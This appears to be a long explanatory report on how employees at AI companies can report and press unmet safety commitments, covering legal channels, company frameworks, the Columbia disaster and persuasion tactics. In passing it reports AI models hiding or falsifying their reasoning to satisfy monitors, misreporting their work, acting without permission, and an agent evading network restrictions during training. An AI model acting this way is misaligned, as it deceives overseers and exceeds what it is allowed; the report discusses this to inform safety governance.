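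Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a bug that exposed users' private chat logs. His report stalled in the official programme until he wrote to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who responded well. Stuckey was defensive with one group and helpful to another within a few months. Wardle may have fared better because he wrote to people he knew, or because by September the company was already under scrutiny for the July attack. By the end of that month OpenAI had also shelved a new model over concerns that its own researchers raised.

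### Executives whom staff call out of touch

Two months later, similar complaints came from more than one company. Drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Multiple employees of leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Researchers and other staff who knew what releasing these models could mean feared that executives would put profits before safety.

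The employees do not agree on a remedy. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. They also disagree about keeping the strongest models for internal use.

One of the employees' worries may help explain why executives and researchers see the risk differently. Companies have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version that satisfies the people monitoring them. An executive may be reassured to read that monitoring found no problems, while the researcher who wrote the summary no longer trusts the method. This is a guess, and none of the employees describes such a case.

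OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's answer is more informative because it includes a step the company says it has already taken, though outsiders cannot easily check how long the delay was or who asked for it. Neither answer addresses the complaint that executives misjudge the danger.

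In public, the leaders say much the same things as their critics. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Amodei has repeatedly called for a slower pace. Employees who call the leaders out of touch could mean that the leaders do not know what recent tests have found, or that the leaders know and accept more risk than the employees would. Mills's sources are anonymous, and some work outside the two companies, so it is hard to tell which complaint is more common.

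The two complaints need different responses. If an executive has lost track of the test results, a researcher can take him through the worst ones. If he has already seen them and still wants to launch, showing him again will probably achieve little, and she needs a rule that binds him or someone with the authority to overrule him.

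## Formal routes for reporting that a safety commitment is not being met

If an executive has seen the worst test results and still wants to launch, a researcher may have to stop trying to persuade him and report the problem to someone who can overrule him. A formal channel specifies who that person is and what should happen next. Such channels range from suggestion boxes to legally protected reports to a regulator.

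### How a formal report differs from a word with the boss

| | Informal word | Formal report |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | Whoever the employee chooses, usually her manager | A recipient named by the company or the law |
| What record it leaves | Often none | A written record that other people may read later |
| What reply the recipient owes | None | Depends on the procedure, which may set a deadline |

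A formal report creates a record, which helps an employee whose concern might otherwise be forgotten. If a researcher tells an executive in a corridor that her team has not finished the biology tests, he may later remember the conversation differently. Filing a report lets her prove what she told him and when.

A formal record also exposes the employee who makes a report. Brooks (2017), in *How Does Perceived Formality Shape Unheard Challenging Voices?*, asked 19 officers in a British police force to sort ways of communicating into formal and informal, and interviewed them about disagreeing with superiors. The officers tended to call a channel formal if it left a record, reached people outside their immediate team, or dealt with work instead of social matters. Many were guarded about using such channels to challenge a superior, mainly because they feared it would hurt their chances of promotion.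 One chief inspector said people are careful in e-mails because "there's no debate that you wrote down XYZ". An inspector who had stopped seeking promotion said she felt much freer to be honest.

All 19 officers agreed on only three formal channels, including the grievance procedure. Colleagues can therefore disagree about what counts as an official complaint. For example, a manager may treat an e-mail as a formal accusation when the employee meant it as a quick, informal message.

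The study covers one police force, which had a steep hierarchy and a strong promotion culture and was under close scrutiny from the police complaints body at the time. AI researchers can change employers more easily than police officers can. Brooks also notes that medical research has found a difference in perceived risk between raising patient safety concerns and raising ordinary operational matters, so the officers' caution may not carry over fully to safety reports.

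Who runs the channel may matter too. *The role of contextual voice efficacy on employee voice and silence* (Huang, 2023) distinguishes formal channels led by management, such as grievance procedures, from those led by employees, such as works councils. Nearly all internal channels at AI companies are led by management, so the company that may have broken its commitment also investigates the report.

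### How the Columbia engineers' requests went astray

A concern can also fail because it reaches the wrong office. When the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Nobody noticed until engineers reviewed the launch film the next day. The film did not show whether the foam had damaged the wing, so the engineers wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

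The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for pictures:

- Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale on the second day of the flight.
- Bob White, a manager at the main contractor, telephoned the NASA manager Lambert Austin on the sixth day, because his staff were worried.
- Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, e-mailed his own engineering managers the same day on behalf of the team analysing the damage.

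Rocha's team had no clear place in the organisation. Under NASA's procedures, the unusual strike should have led to a "Tiger Team" with defined responsibilities, but managers never gave the engineers that status. Teaching slides from NASA (2013) list "And who owns us?" among the team's unanswered questions. Without direction from the people running the mission, the engineers felt more comfortable going through their own chain of command.

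Rocha's request for pictures went through the engineering department, which was the wrong chain for an urgent request. During a flight, such a request was supposed to go through the Mission Evaluation Room to the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, and then to the officer who dealt with the military. Because of the route Rocha's request took, managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

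On the seventh day Hale asked the military to start planning, though he first called someone other than the official contact. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the requests. She asked four managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and all four said no. She did not ask the team analysing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it.

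The board criticised managers for asking who wanted the photographs instead of whether they were worth having. It also pointed out that the managers who worried about proper channels were themselves relying on informal advice. A tile expert had told them the damage would be a maintenance matter, but he was not an expert on the reinforced panels along the front edge of the wing, which the foam might have hit.

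The engineers then learned that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need", according to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission* (2013). But they needed the pictures to show how bad the damage was. As before the Challenger launch, the engineers bore the burden of proof.

Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and reminding his managers of the posters around NASA that told staff to speak up if something was unsafe. He never sent it, later explaining that he did not want to jump the chain of command. The engineers also mistook the refusal for a final answer to their request, although Ham has said she did not know the team wanted pictures.

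Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Ham had reportedly said that nothing could be done even if pictures showed damage. The board later asked NASA to test that assumption, and NASA concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

A better route might not have been enough, because managers already believed that foam was harmless, and foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Rocha later tried again through mission operations, which was closer to the proper channel, but managers refused and by then considered the matter "a dead issue", according to NASA. The official route would probably have helped most on the sixth day, when it would have forced the Mission Management Team to consider the engineers' reasons before deciding.

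The official safety staff did not help either. NASA's most senior safety official heard about the possible request but left the decision to the shuttle managers. Safety representatives attended the relevant meetings but, in the board's view, were too passive to serve as a channel for dissent. Similarly, a company can appoint a safety officer and still have nobody who will press staff concerns.

A researcher at an AI company might tell the head of research that the biology tests are incomplete, while a launch committee she has never met decides on the release. She can ask the head of research in writing who makes that decision, whether the committee has seen her request, and whether any refusal is a response to that request. Asking these questions would have exposed the confusion at NASA, and it is easier than asking whether a manager is being irresponsible.

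### What staff leave out of official channels

Even a channel that staff use often may miss the most serious problems if they use it only to suggest helpful ideas, a pattern Morrison noted in her later review.

Knoll and Redman (2015), in *Does the Presence of Voice Imply the Absence of Silence?*, surveyed staff at the British branch of a multinational technology company. Staff who spoke up through schemes run by the employer, such as suggestion schemes and voluntary meetings with management, could still stay silent to avoid upsetting colleagues or disrupting the workplace. This combination was more common among employees with a strong emotional attachment to the company and less common among those who were deeply engaged in their jobs.

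The result for attachment should concern AI companies that recruit people who believe in their mission. A loyal employee may submit ten ideas for better tests but say nothing about a test her team skipped, because she doesn't want to damage a company she thinks is better than its rivals. However, a survey at one company cannot show that the schemes cause silence, because employees may have held the same things back before the schemes existed.

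A busy suggestion box is therefore weak evidence that staff would report a broken safety commitment. A company would learn more by tracking how many reports alleged a breach, how many it upheld and what changed. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list staff channels for reporting and responding to incidents among the things developers should disclose about models they use internally. They suggest giving the public a summary and sharing sensitive details with regulators or trusted outsiders. The summary could show that nobody uses a channel, but not why.

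### The 2024 dispute over leaving OpenAI

AI staff began to demand better protection after a dispute about what former employees could say. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company, and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused, although the equity made up most of his family's net worth.

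Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the terms, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

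The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a former employee who spoke to a journalist risked losing a large part of her savings. The agreements applied to people who had left, but current employees also knew they would leave one day.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research at OpenAI, raised his concerns inside the company. He said that he wrote a memo about weak security and shared it with board members, that the company then gave him a formal warning, and that it cited the memo as one reason for dismissing him in 2024. OpenAI linked the dismissal to a leak of information and said his concerns had not led to it. Outsiders cannot settle which account is right, but the case shows why a right to approach the board is worth more if the company has put it in writing.

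On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism, and for protection for staff who go public after other routes fail.

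The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A lawyer could help an employee who reported fraud, but might be able to do little for one who reported that the company had ignored its own safety policy.

### How far California closed the gap

A year later, California's expert working group agreed. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked academics and policy specialists for advice after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn what companies do not publish. They explained that a company might break no law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy, so an employee who reported this would not be covered by protections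 that depend on a legal violation.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, closes much of this gap for the largest companies. It requires "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so violating the framework can now be illegal. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

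The law forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, which at a large developer includes breaking its own framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information but does not need proof.

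The employee's report is protected if she makes it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process, give the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If the report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

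These rules address several of the reasons researchers have found for employees staying silent. A monthly update makes reporting seem less futile, at least if it contains more than "we are looking into it". Anonymity reduces the fear of reprisal, though it offers less protection if only three people know that the tests stopped at 60 tasks.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biology tester clearly qualifies, but a contractor, or a sales engineer who sees an e-mail about the skipped test, may not. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects any employee who tells the government or a superior about what she reasonably believes is a violation of state law. Since SB 53 made following the framework a legal duty, the older law probably protects the sales engineer, although courts have not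 yet tested the two laws together.

SB 53 does not require smaller developers to follow a framework. If an employee at one of these companies reports a broken internal rule, the breach may be legal unless it also creates a catastrophic danger.

Timing is another difficulty. The clause about violations protects reports that a developer has broken the law, but on the Friday before a Monday launch, the company may only be planning to skip its promised tests. A researcher could argue that the plan itself creates a danger, but she would need reasonable cause to believe the danger is catastrophic, and she would need the missing tests to find that out. A quarterly report to directors would also arrive too late to change the launch date.

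The company can also change the commitment. SB 53 lets a large developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. An employee who reports a breach should therefore save the clause's wording and date, if she can do so without taking confidential documents.

Neither SB 53 nor the older law clearly protects an employee who goes to a journalist. An employee who is unsure whether these laws protect her should talk to her own lawyer before sending anything, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

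### What European rules add

The European Union has a binding AI Act and a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, that helps developers show they meet it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Its safety chapter asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture". In the chapter's examples of such a culture, staff feel comfortable raising concerns and know where to take them. The company acts on internal reports, tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, and does not retaliate against a worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that she has reasonable grounds to believe.

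These are examples of a healthy culture, so a signatory that neglects one has not necessarily broken the code. But regulators can ask about them, and surveying staff on whether they feel able to speak up could reveal more than checking that a hotline exists.

In the EU, the binding rules are in the whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors, trainees and former staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers may go straight to the authorities, and in some cases they may also go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

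The EU Whistleblower Directive covers a breach of a company's safety framework only if it also breaches EU law. For the most powerful models, employees will often be able to argue that it does, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and developers that have signed the EU's code of practice use their frameworks to show that they do. An employee in San Francisco may still find it hard to use protections that national courts in Europe enforce.

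### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

The companies' own clauses matter most to an employee who wants a quick decision and does not think the problem belongs with a regulator. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised a process for staff to report possible noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It promised to protect staff who reported from retaliation and to let them go to the board if the report concerned the officer's own conduct. It also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

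OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let any employee report possible violations through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. The company said it would track and investigate reports and correct the breaches it confirmed. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 describes which internal bodies review safety decisions but has no comparable clause for staff, who have to rely on Google's general code of conduct and its ethics helpline. Neither treats a breach of the framework as a separate category.

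| Route | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Who must hear of it | Is breaking the framework reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2025 edition) | Staff | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework (2025 edition) | Any employee | Yes, by hotline | Not specified in the framework | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025 edition) | No staff clause | Only through Google's general helpline | Not specified | Not expressly |
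| SB 53, internal process | Risk staff at large developers | Yes | Officers and directors, quarterly | Yes |
| SB 53, outside report | Risk staff | Not guaranteed by the clause | Attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, at large developers |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | Yes, through the AI Office's tool | The company's channel or the authorities | Only if it also breaches EU law |

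These clauses are from last year's editions, so staff should check the current wording before relying on them. Anthropic's clause was the most specific about who receives a report, but it sent most complaints to the officer who also interprets the policy. An employee who thought the officer had misread a clause would be asking him to judge his own reading, and could reach the board only by showing that her complaint concerned his conduct.

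Stelling and colleagues treat reporting channels as one part of risk governance, along with decision-making, audits, board oversight and risk culture. The median company scored 20% for governance, while a company that adopted all of the industry's best practices would have scored 75%, the widest gap in any category. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether managers had dealt with reports properly. Governance may also be the easiest area to improve, since banks and airlines already have procedures that AI companies could copy. All these scores date from before SB 53 took effect.

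### Reports and disputes since then

So far outsiders have tested the new law, SB 53, more visibly than staff have. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The two sides disagreed about what the framework's wording required. A company will probably respond to an employee's report in the same way, so the report should describe what happened, quote the clause, and explain why the company's reading of it is wrong.

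It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives before the July attack on Hugging Face also used the company's internal channels. Under SB 53, an e-mail to an executive with authority over the sender can count as a protected report if it meets the law's other conditions. But the law requires monthly updates only for people who use the company's anonymous process, so an employee who e-mails an executive and hears nothing may want to file the same concern through that process too.

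Reporting to an outside evaluator is a less certain route, because SB 53 does not list nonprofit evaluators such as METR among its recipients. A researcher who tells an evaluator about a skipped test may be doing what the company's review process needs, but she may not have the legal protection she would have if she told the attorney general.

The number of employees who have used the protected routes is not yet public. SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual, anonymized summary of staff reports starting in 2027. A low number will be hard to interpret because it could mean that companies are keeping their promises, that they are fixing problems internally, or that employees do not trust the channel.

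## Getting leaders to carry out a safety framework

A regulator may fine a company for breaking its safety framework, but safety staff still need the executives who control the launch date and the budget to get a missing test done. Staff in this position have an advantage over people selling a new issue, because leaders have already agreed in public that the problem matters.

The argument therefore shifts to narrower questions. Leaders may say that the clause doesn't apply because the new model is only a small update. They may agree that it applies but dispute what it requires, such as whether last month's results still count. Or they may accept all of that and argue about who will give up the computers and engineers the test needs, which are usually busy with other work. A researcher should find out early which of these objections she faces, because reading the clause again to an executive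 who is short of computers won't change his mind.

A company's prior agreement to a safety framework can also make it more awkward to raise a concern. Executives can turn down a new idea without embarrassment, but refusing to keep a commitment means admitting a breach, which gives them a reason to deny that the commitment applies. A researcher may get further by asking how the company plans to meet the commitment before the deadline than by asking why it hasn't met it.

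### How specialists without authority get their way

Many companies employ specialists who have to get colleagues to follow rules that the specialists cannot enforce. *In Their Profession's Service* (Daudigeos, 2013) is a study of the workplace safety staff of a multinational construction company. The safety researchers Rae and Provan describe the study in detail in their podcast *How do safety professionals influence?* and identify the company as Vinci of France. Over 18 months, Daudigeos watched work on building sites and read safety documents, then did 40 interviews with safety staff, managers and workers in eight subsidiaries. He later did 18 more interviews across the group, choosing subsidiaries that differed in size, location, profits and accident record.

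The safety staff had little influence in subsidiaries that were short of money or had few accidents, and much more in those with a poor safety record. An AI safety team may likewise find executives most attentive after an incident and least attentive during a quiet year, when it would be easiest to prepare.

Within those limits, the staff gained authority from relationships. They showed that powerful managers supported them and pointed to what regulators, unions and other companies were doing. They also changed their argument to suit the listener, talking about money to one manager and rules to another, and told stories about sites where a change had worked. They made themselves part of routine procedures such as work permits, inspections and design reviews, which let them influence decisions regularly. If a manager still resisted, they warned of legal trouble.

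Some of this was not quite honest. One safety officer who wanted a site to stop using a material told the manager about a government report on its health effects, although the report had found no information suggesting that the material was harmful. Rae warns that people who are good at switching arguments can also use that skill to avoid changing their own minds. He recommends admitting when the evidence for a request is weak, so that managers learn to take notice when it is strong. An AI researcher has even more reason to do this, because her executives can often check her claims, and one exaggeration could make her lose the next argument.

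Experts can gain influence through the problems they work on and the tools they build, as well as through personal relationships. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) compared the risk managers of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence in theory, but Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside their own specialism. Saxon's group kept looking for important problems it could apply its expertise to. It built tools to spread this expertise, such as a quarterly risk report, using business managers' knowledge but keeping control of the design. It also made sure everybody could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

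*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), a longer paper by the same researchers, draws on five years of research at two British banks and treats toolmaking as central to how experts compete for managers' attention. An AI safety team could build a similar tool from its company's framework, such as a one-page table listing each obligation that applies to the next release, who has to meet it, by when, and whether they have. Homewood and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers do much the same by turning the framework into a list of controls and checking each one. If the launch committee looks at the table every week, an unfinished test will come up without anyone having to accuse a colleague. But a comparison of two banks cannot rule out other reasons for Saxon's success, such as a chief executive who cared more about risk.

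Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) found in *Legitimating the legitimate* that most companies had hired ethics officers to help respond to outsiders' doubts about the company, but that the officers then had trouble getting their own colleagues to accept the role. The researchers interviewed 40 officers, according to Diepenbrock (2017) in *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*. Some avoided the word "ethics" and talked about integrity or business principles instead. Others reported how many staff they had trained or how many calls the ethics hotline had received, but a rise in calls might mean either that staff trust the hotline or that more of them are behaving badly.

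Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, pointed out that when an ethics officer does a good job, nothing happens, which makes it hard to justify the budget. A safety test that finds nothing looks wasteful too. Safety staff might do better to report the problems they found that the company then fixed before release, because an executive can see what each one would have cost. They will probably also meet some hostility. *Growth through ethical identity work*, a later study by den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues, found that coworkers see ethics officers as threatening and that the officers feel threatened in return.

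### Whether it helps to quote the rule

A survey suggests the construction staff were wise to keep legal arguments in reserve. Madigan, Way and colleagues (2020), in *Influencing organizational decision-makers*, asked 385 workplace safety professionals which tactics they used to influence decision-makers and how well their attempts had gone. People who relied on facts and logic reported more success, as did those who linked their requests to the listener's values and goals. Those who offered a favour in exchange reported less success, as did those who used "legitimating", which means appealing to rules or a higher authority.

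This seems to count against citing a safety framework, which is a set of rules. But the respondents judged their own success, and a survey cannot show whether the tactic caused the result. If safety staff quote the rules mainly after a manager has refused everything else, as they did at Vinci, they will be using the rules in the hardest cases, and the rules will seem less effective than they are. Leaders also approved the framework themselves, unlike most rules. Asking a chief executive to do what he has publicly promised appeals to his own values as well as to a rule, much like the arguments that did best in the surveys by Mayer and colleagues.

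Rae and Provan add that pressure can get people to act without convincing them. This matters less if a company has to run a test once before a launch, because the results will be just as useful whether or not the executive wanted them. It matters more if the company has to watch for signs of danger every day, because a manager who complies reluctantly can follow the instructions and still miss the dangers they were meant to catch. A researcher who fails to persuade can therefore rely on the rule for a single test, but for continuing work she needs the manager to understand why the work is important.

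### Four kinds of obligation

The best approach, and the excuses to expect, depend on how the company worded its promise. Some clauses have a fixed trigger, such as a date or a release, while others apply only if somebody judges that a condition has been met. Some promise money, staff or computers. Some dangers do not appear in the framework.

| Obligation | What people argue about | Approach with the most support | How leaders can escape |
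|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | Whether the work is complete | Put it on the schedule early, give the reason with the clause, and offer the cheapest way to comply | Redefine "complete" or "release" |
| Judgement | What the evidence means | Agree beforehand what result would count, and involve a specialist whom leaders trust | Decide that the condition has not been met yet |
| Resources | How much, and by when | Turn the promise into a dated budget and report what arrived | Postpone, or count differently |
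| Not in the text | Whether the company should act at all | Sell it as a new issue, using the framework's purpose and other companies' promises | Reply that the framework does not require it |

The support is indirect in every row, since it comes from hospitals, banks, building sites and ordinary offices.

### Fixed triggers

A promise to publish a risk report every six months, or to finish a test before any release, leaves little to argue about once the date arrives. Safety staff should therefore do most of their work earlier, when the test is still one item on a schedule. They can also settle definitions then. For example, it is easy to agree on which version of the model must be tested well before launch, but the question becomes contentious in launch week, when the answer may delay the release by five days.

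Leaders can still avoid a framework's requirements by reinterpreting its terms. They might call a launch a "preview" so that it doesn't count as a release, or call a new model a minor update so that the old results carry over. They might also accept that the company has missed a requirement and launch anyway, since few frameworks specify what happens after a breach.

Homewood and colleagues set out what a company could do if it fails an outside review it commissioned. In the least demanding version of their proposal, it carries on as before. In stricter versions, it delays certain actions, such as a launch, until it complies in key areas or in all of them. A company that has not chosen in advance will have to choose during launch week, when delay is most expensive. Safety staff could ask for a decision months earlier, when executives do not yet know which launch it will affect.

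### Judgement calls and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Many of a safety framework's most important obligations apply only once someone decides that a model is dangerous enough, or that its safeguards are too weak. An executive who wants to launch can avoid these obligations without openly refusing them, by repeatedly saying that the evidence is interesting but not yet sufficient.

The best defence is to agree on the standard before anyone has seen the results. Suppose the testers and the launch team agree in April that a model fails if it acts without permission more often than the previous model did. In June the launch team can still dispute the tests, but it will find it harder to change the standard. It also helps to give the results to a specialist who has no stake in the dispute.

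OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a standard can stop a major release. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped the plan because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών* reports that the launch was days or weeks away. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

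Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She described a trade-off between giving up too easily, which OpenAI calls laziness, and pushing past the model's limits. The model had improved on the first problem but got worse on the second.

Months earlier, OpenAI executives had turned down employees who asked for better monitoring. Two differences may explain why the testers' warning succeeded. The testers could show that the new model did worse than the old one on qualities the company already measured, while the earlier employees were warning about something that had not yet happened. By September the company had also been through the attack on Hugging Face, which was comparable to a bad year for accidents at a Vinci subsidiary.

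There are other explanations. A model that misreports its work and ignores instructions is a poor product, and business customers would probably have complained. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. On 20 September, one of its agents got around network restrictions during training, and the company then paused much of its work on its most capable models, although Mint reports that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for slower development, which would have made a risky launch embarrassing.

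OpenAI may also have lost less than it seemed by holding the model back. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI will keep refining the underlying model, which could contribute to later versions. But the company announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, so it gave up a good opportunity for publicity.

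The public knows about the standard mainly from OpenAI, which applied it, and the press accounts do not connect the decision to a particular clause of the Preparedness Framework. It is also unclear how consistently OpenAI applies the standard. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Those were different tests, so the two decisions may be consistent. The case is good evidence that test results can stop a launch, but weaker evidence that any particular way of presenting them works, because nobody has described how the researchers made their argument.

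### Promises of resources and the superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying that it would spread the work across the company.

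OpenAI never gave Leike's team the resources it had promised, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024), which cites earlier reporting by a Fortune colleague. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they would delay releases if the company had not reached its safety bar. As Axios reported it, their reply did not address the missing computing power.

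Although the promise specified a percentage, it gave the team little to hold the company to. If OpenAI had divided the computing power evenly over the four years, the team would have received 5% of the 2023 total each year. But OpenAI could have left most of it to the fourth year and given the team very little by May 2024 without clearly breaking its word. The 2023 total was out of date as soon as the company bought more computers. The team also had to compete for machines with products that had paying customers.

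Leaders may have had several reasons for not delivering the computing power. ChatGPT's popularity had left OpenAI short of it, so nearly every team wanted more than it got. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and probably had less influence after Altman returned. Executives may also have doubted that the team could make good use of so many machines. All of these reasons could have applied, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered. Leike was a departing critic who soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint agrees with Fortune's reporting.

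A safety team with a similar promise should ask for dates and quantities as soon as possible after the announcement, while leaders are still enjoying the credit for it. A promise of "two hundred machines by 1 October, and another two hundred by January" is much harder to postpone than a promise of a share of a total. The team can then send the finance department a monthly chart of what it was due and what it received. A similar tool helped Saxon's risk managers, and the chart shows the shortfall to people who usually notice when figures don't match. The team should also report what it did with the machines it got, since an executive may otherwise conclude that more would be wasted.

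Leike's resignation drew public attention and a reply from the company's leaders, but it did not bring the team back. Like other forms of exit, it probably did more to inform outsiders than to get the company to keep its promise.

Promises to develop something raise the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Until a company has said what it will build and by when, nobody can show that it is late.

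### Dangers the framework leaves out

A researcher may discover a risk that the company's safety framework doesn't cover. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks mostly focus on risks their writers had already thought of, such as biological weapons and hacking. Companies mostly described open research questions, instead of safeguards, for the risk of people losing control of a model.

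In this situation she has no promise to cite and has to sell the issue from the beginning, but she can still appeal to the framework's stated purpose. That purpose is usually to prevent catastrophes, and a leader who accepts it would find it hard to dismiss a new route to catastrophe as irrelevant. She can ask for something small, such as a week to check whether other models behave the same way.

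The researcher can also cite competitors' safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a safety measure, others can no longer easily claim that it is impractical. They calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If a rival already tests for the danger, the researcher can show the rival's clause to her own executives, just as safety staff at Vinci pointed to other companies' practices. If no rival has acted, this approach fails, and leaders may use the comparison against her.

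Comparisons with competitors can also weaken existing safety promises. Several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have released, so one careless launch can lower the standard for all of them. A researcher who hears that a new model is no worse than a rival's can ask what the new model would do that the rival's does not.

The most common reply she gets will probably be that the framework doesn't require any of this. She can agree, and ask whether it should. If the company is already revising the framework, she can offer a draft clause. Otherwise, she can offer to add the danger to the list that the launch committee reviews. That doesn't commit anyone to a decision, but it makes it less likely that everyone forgets the danger.

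### When the company rewrites the promise

A company can also escape an obligation by deleting it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic explained that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. This is a serious argument, and its strength depends on what competitors would do. But the timing also fits other explanations. Models were becoming more capable, and the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, are slow and expensive to build. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are weak but gets harder as they approach its limits. Anthropic also needed revenue and investment to compete. The company may have believed its stated reason and also found it convenient. It is not publicly known what its safety staff argued, or whether they wanted to keep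 the pledge.

The rewrite shows that even a firm promise protects the public only as long as leaders want to keep it or someone can make them. A researcher who relies only on a clause's wording may lose her argument if leaders rewrite it, but if she has also explained what the clause was meant to prevent, she can still argue from that purpose.

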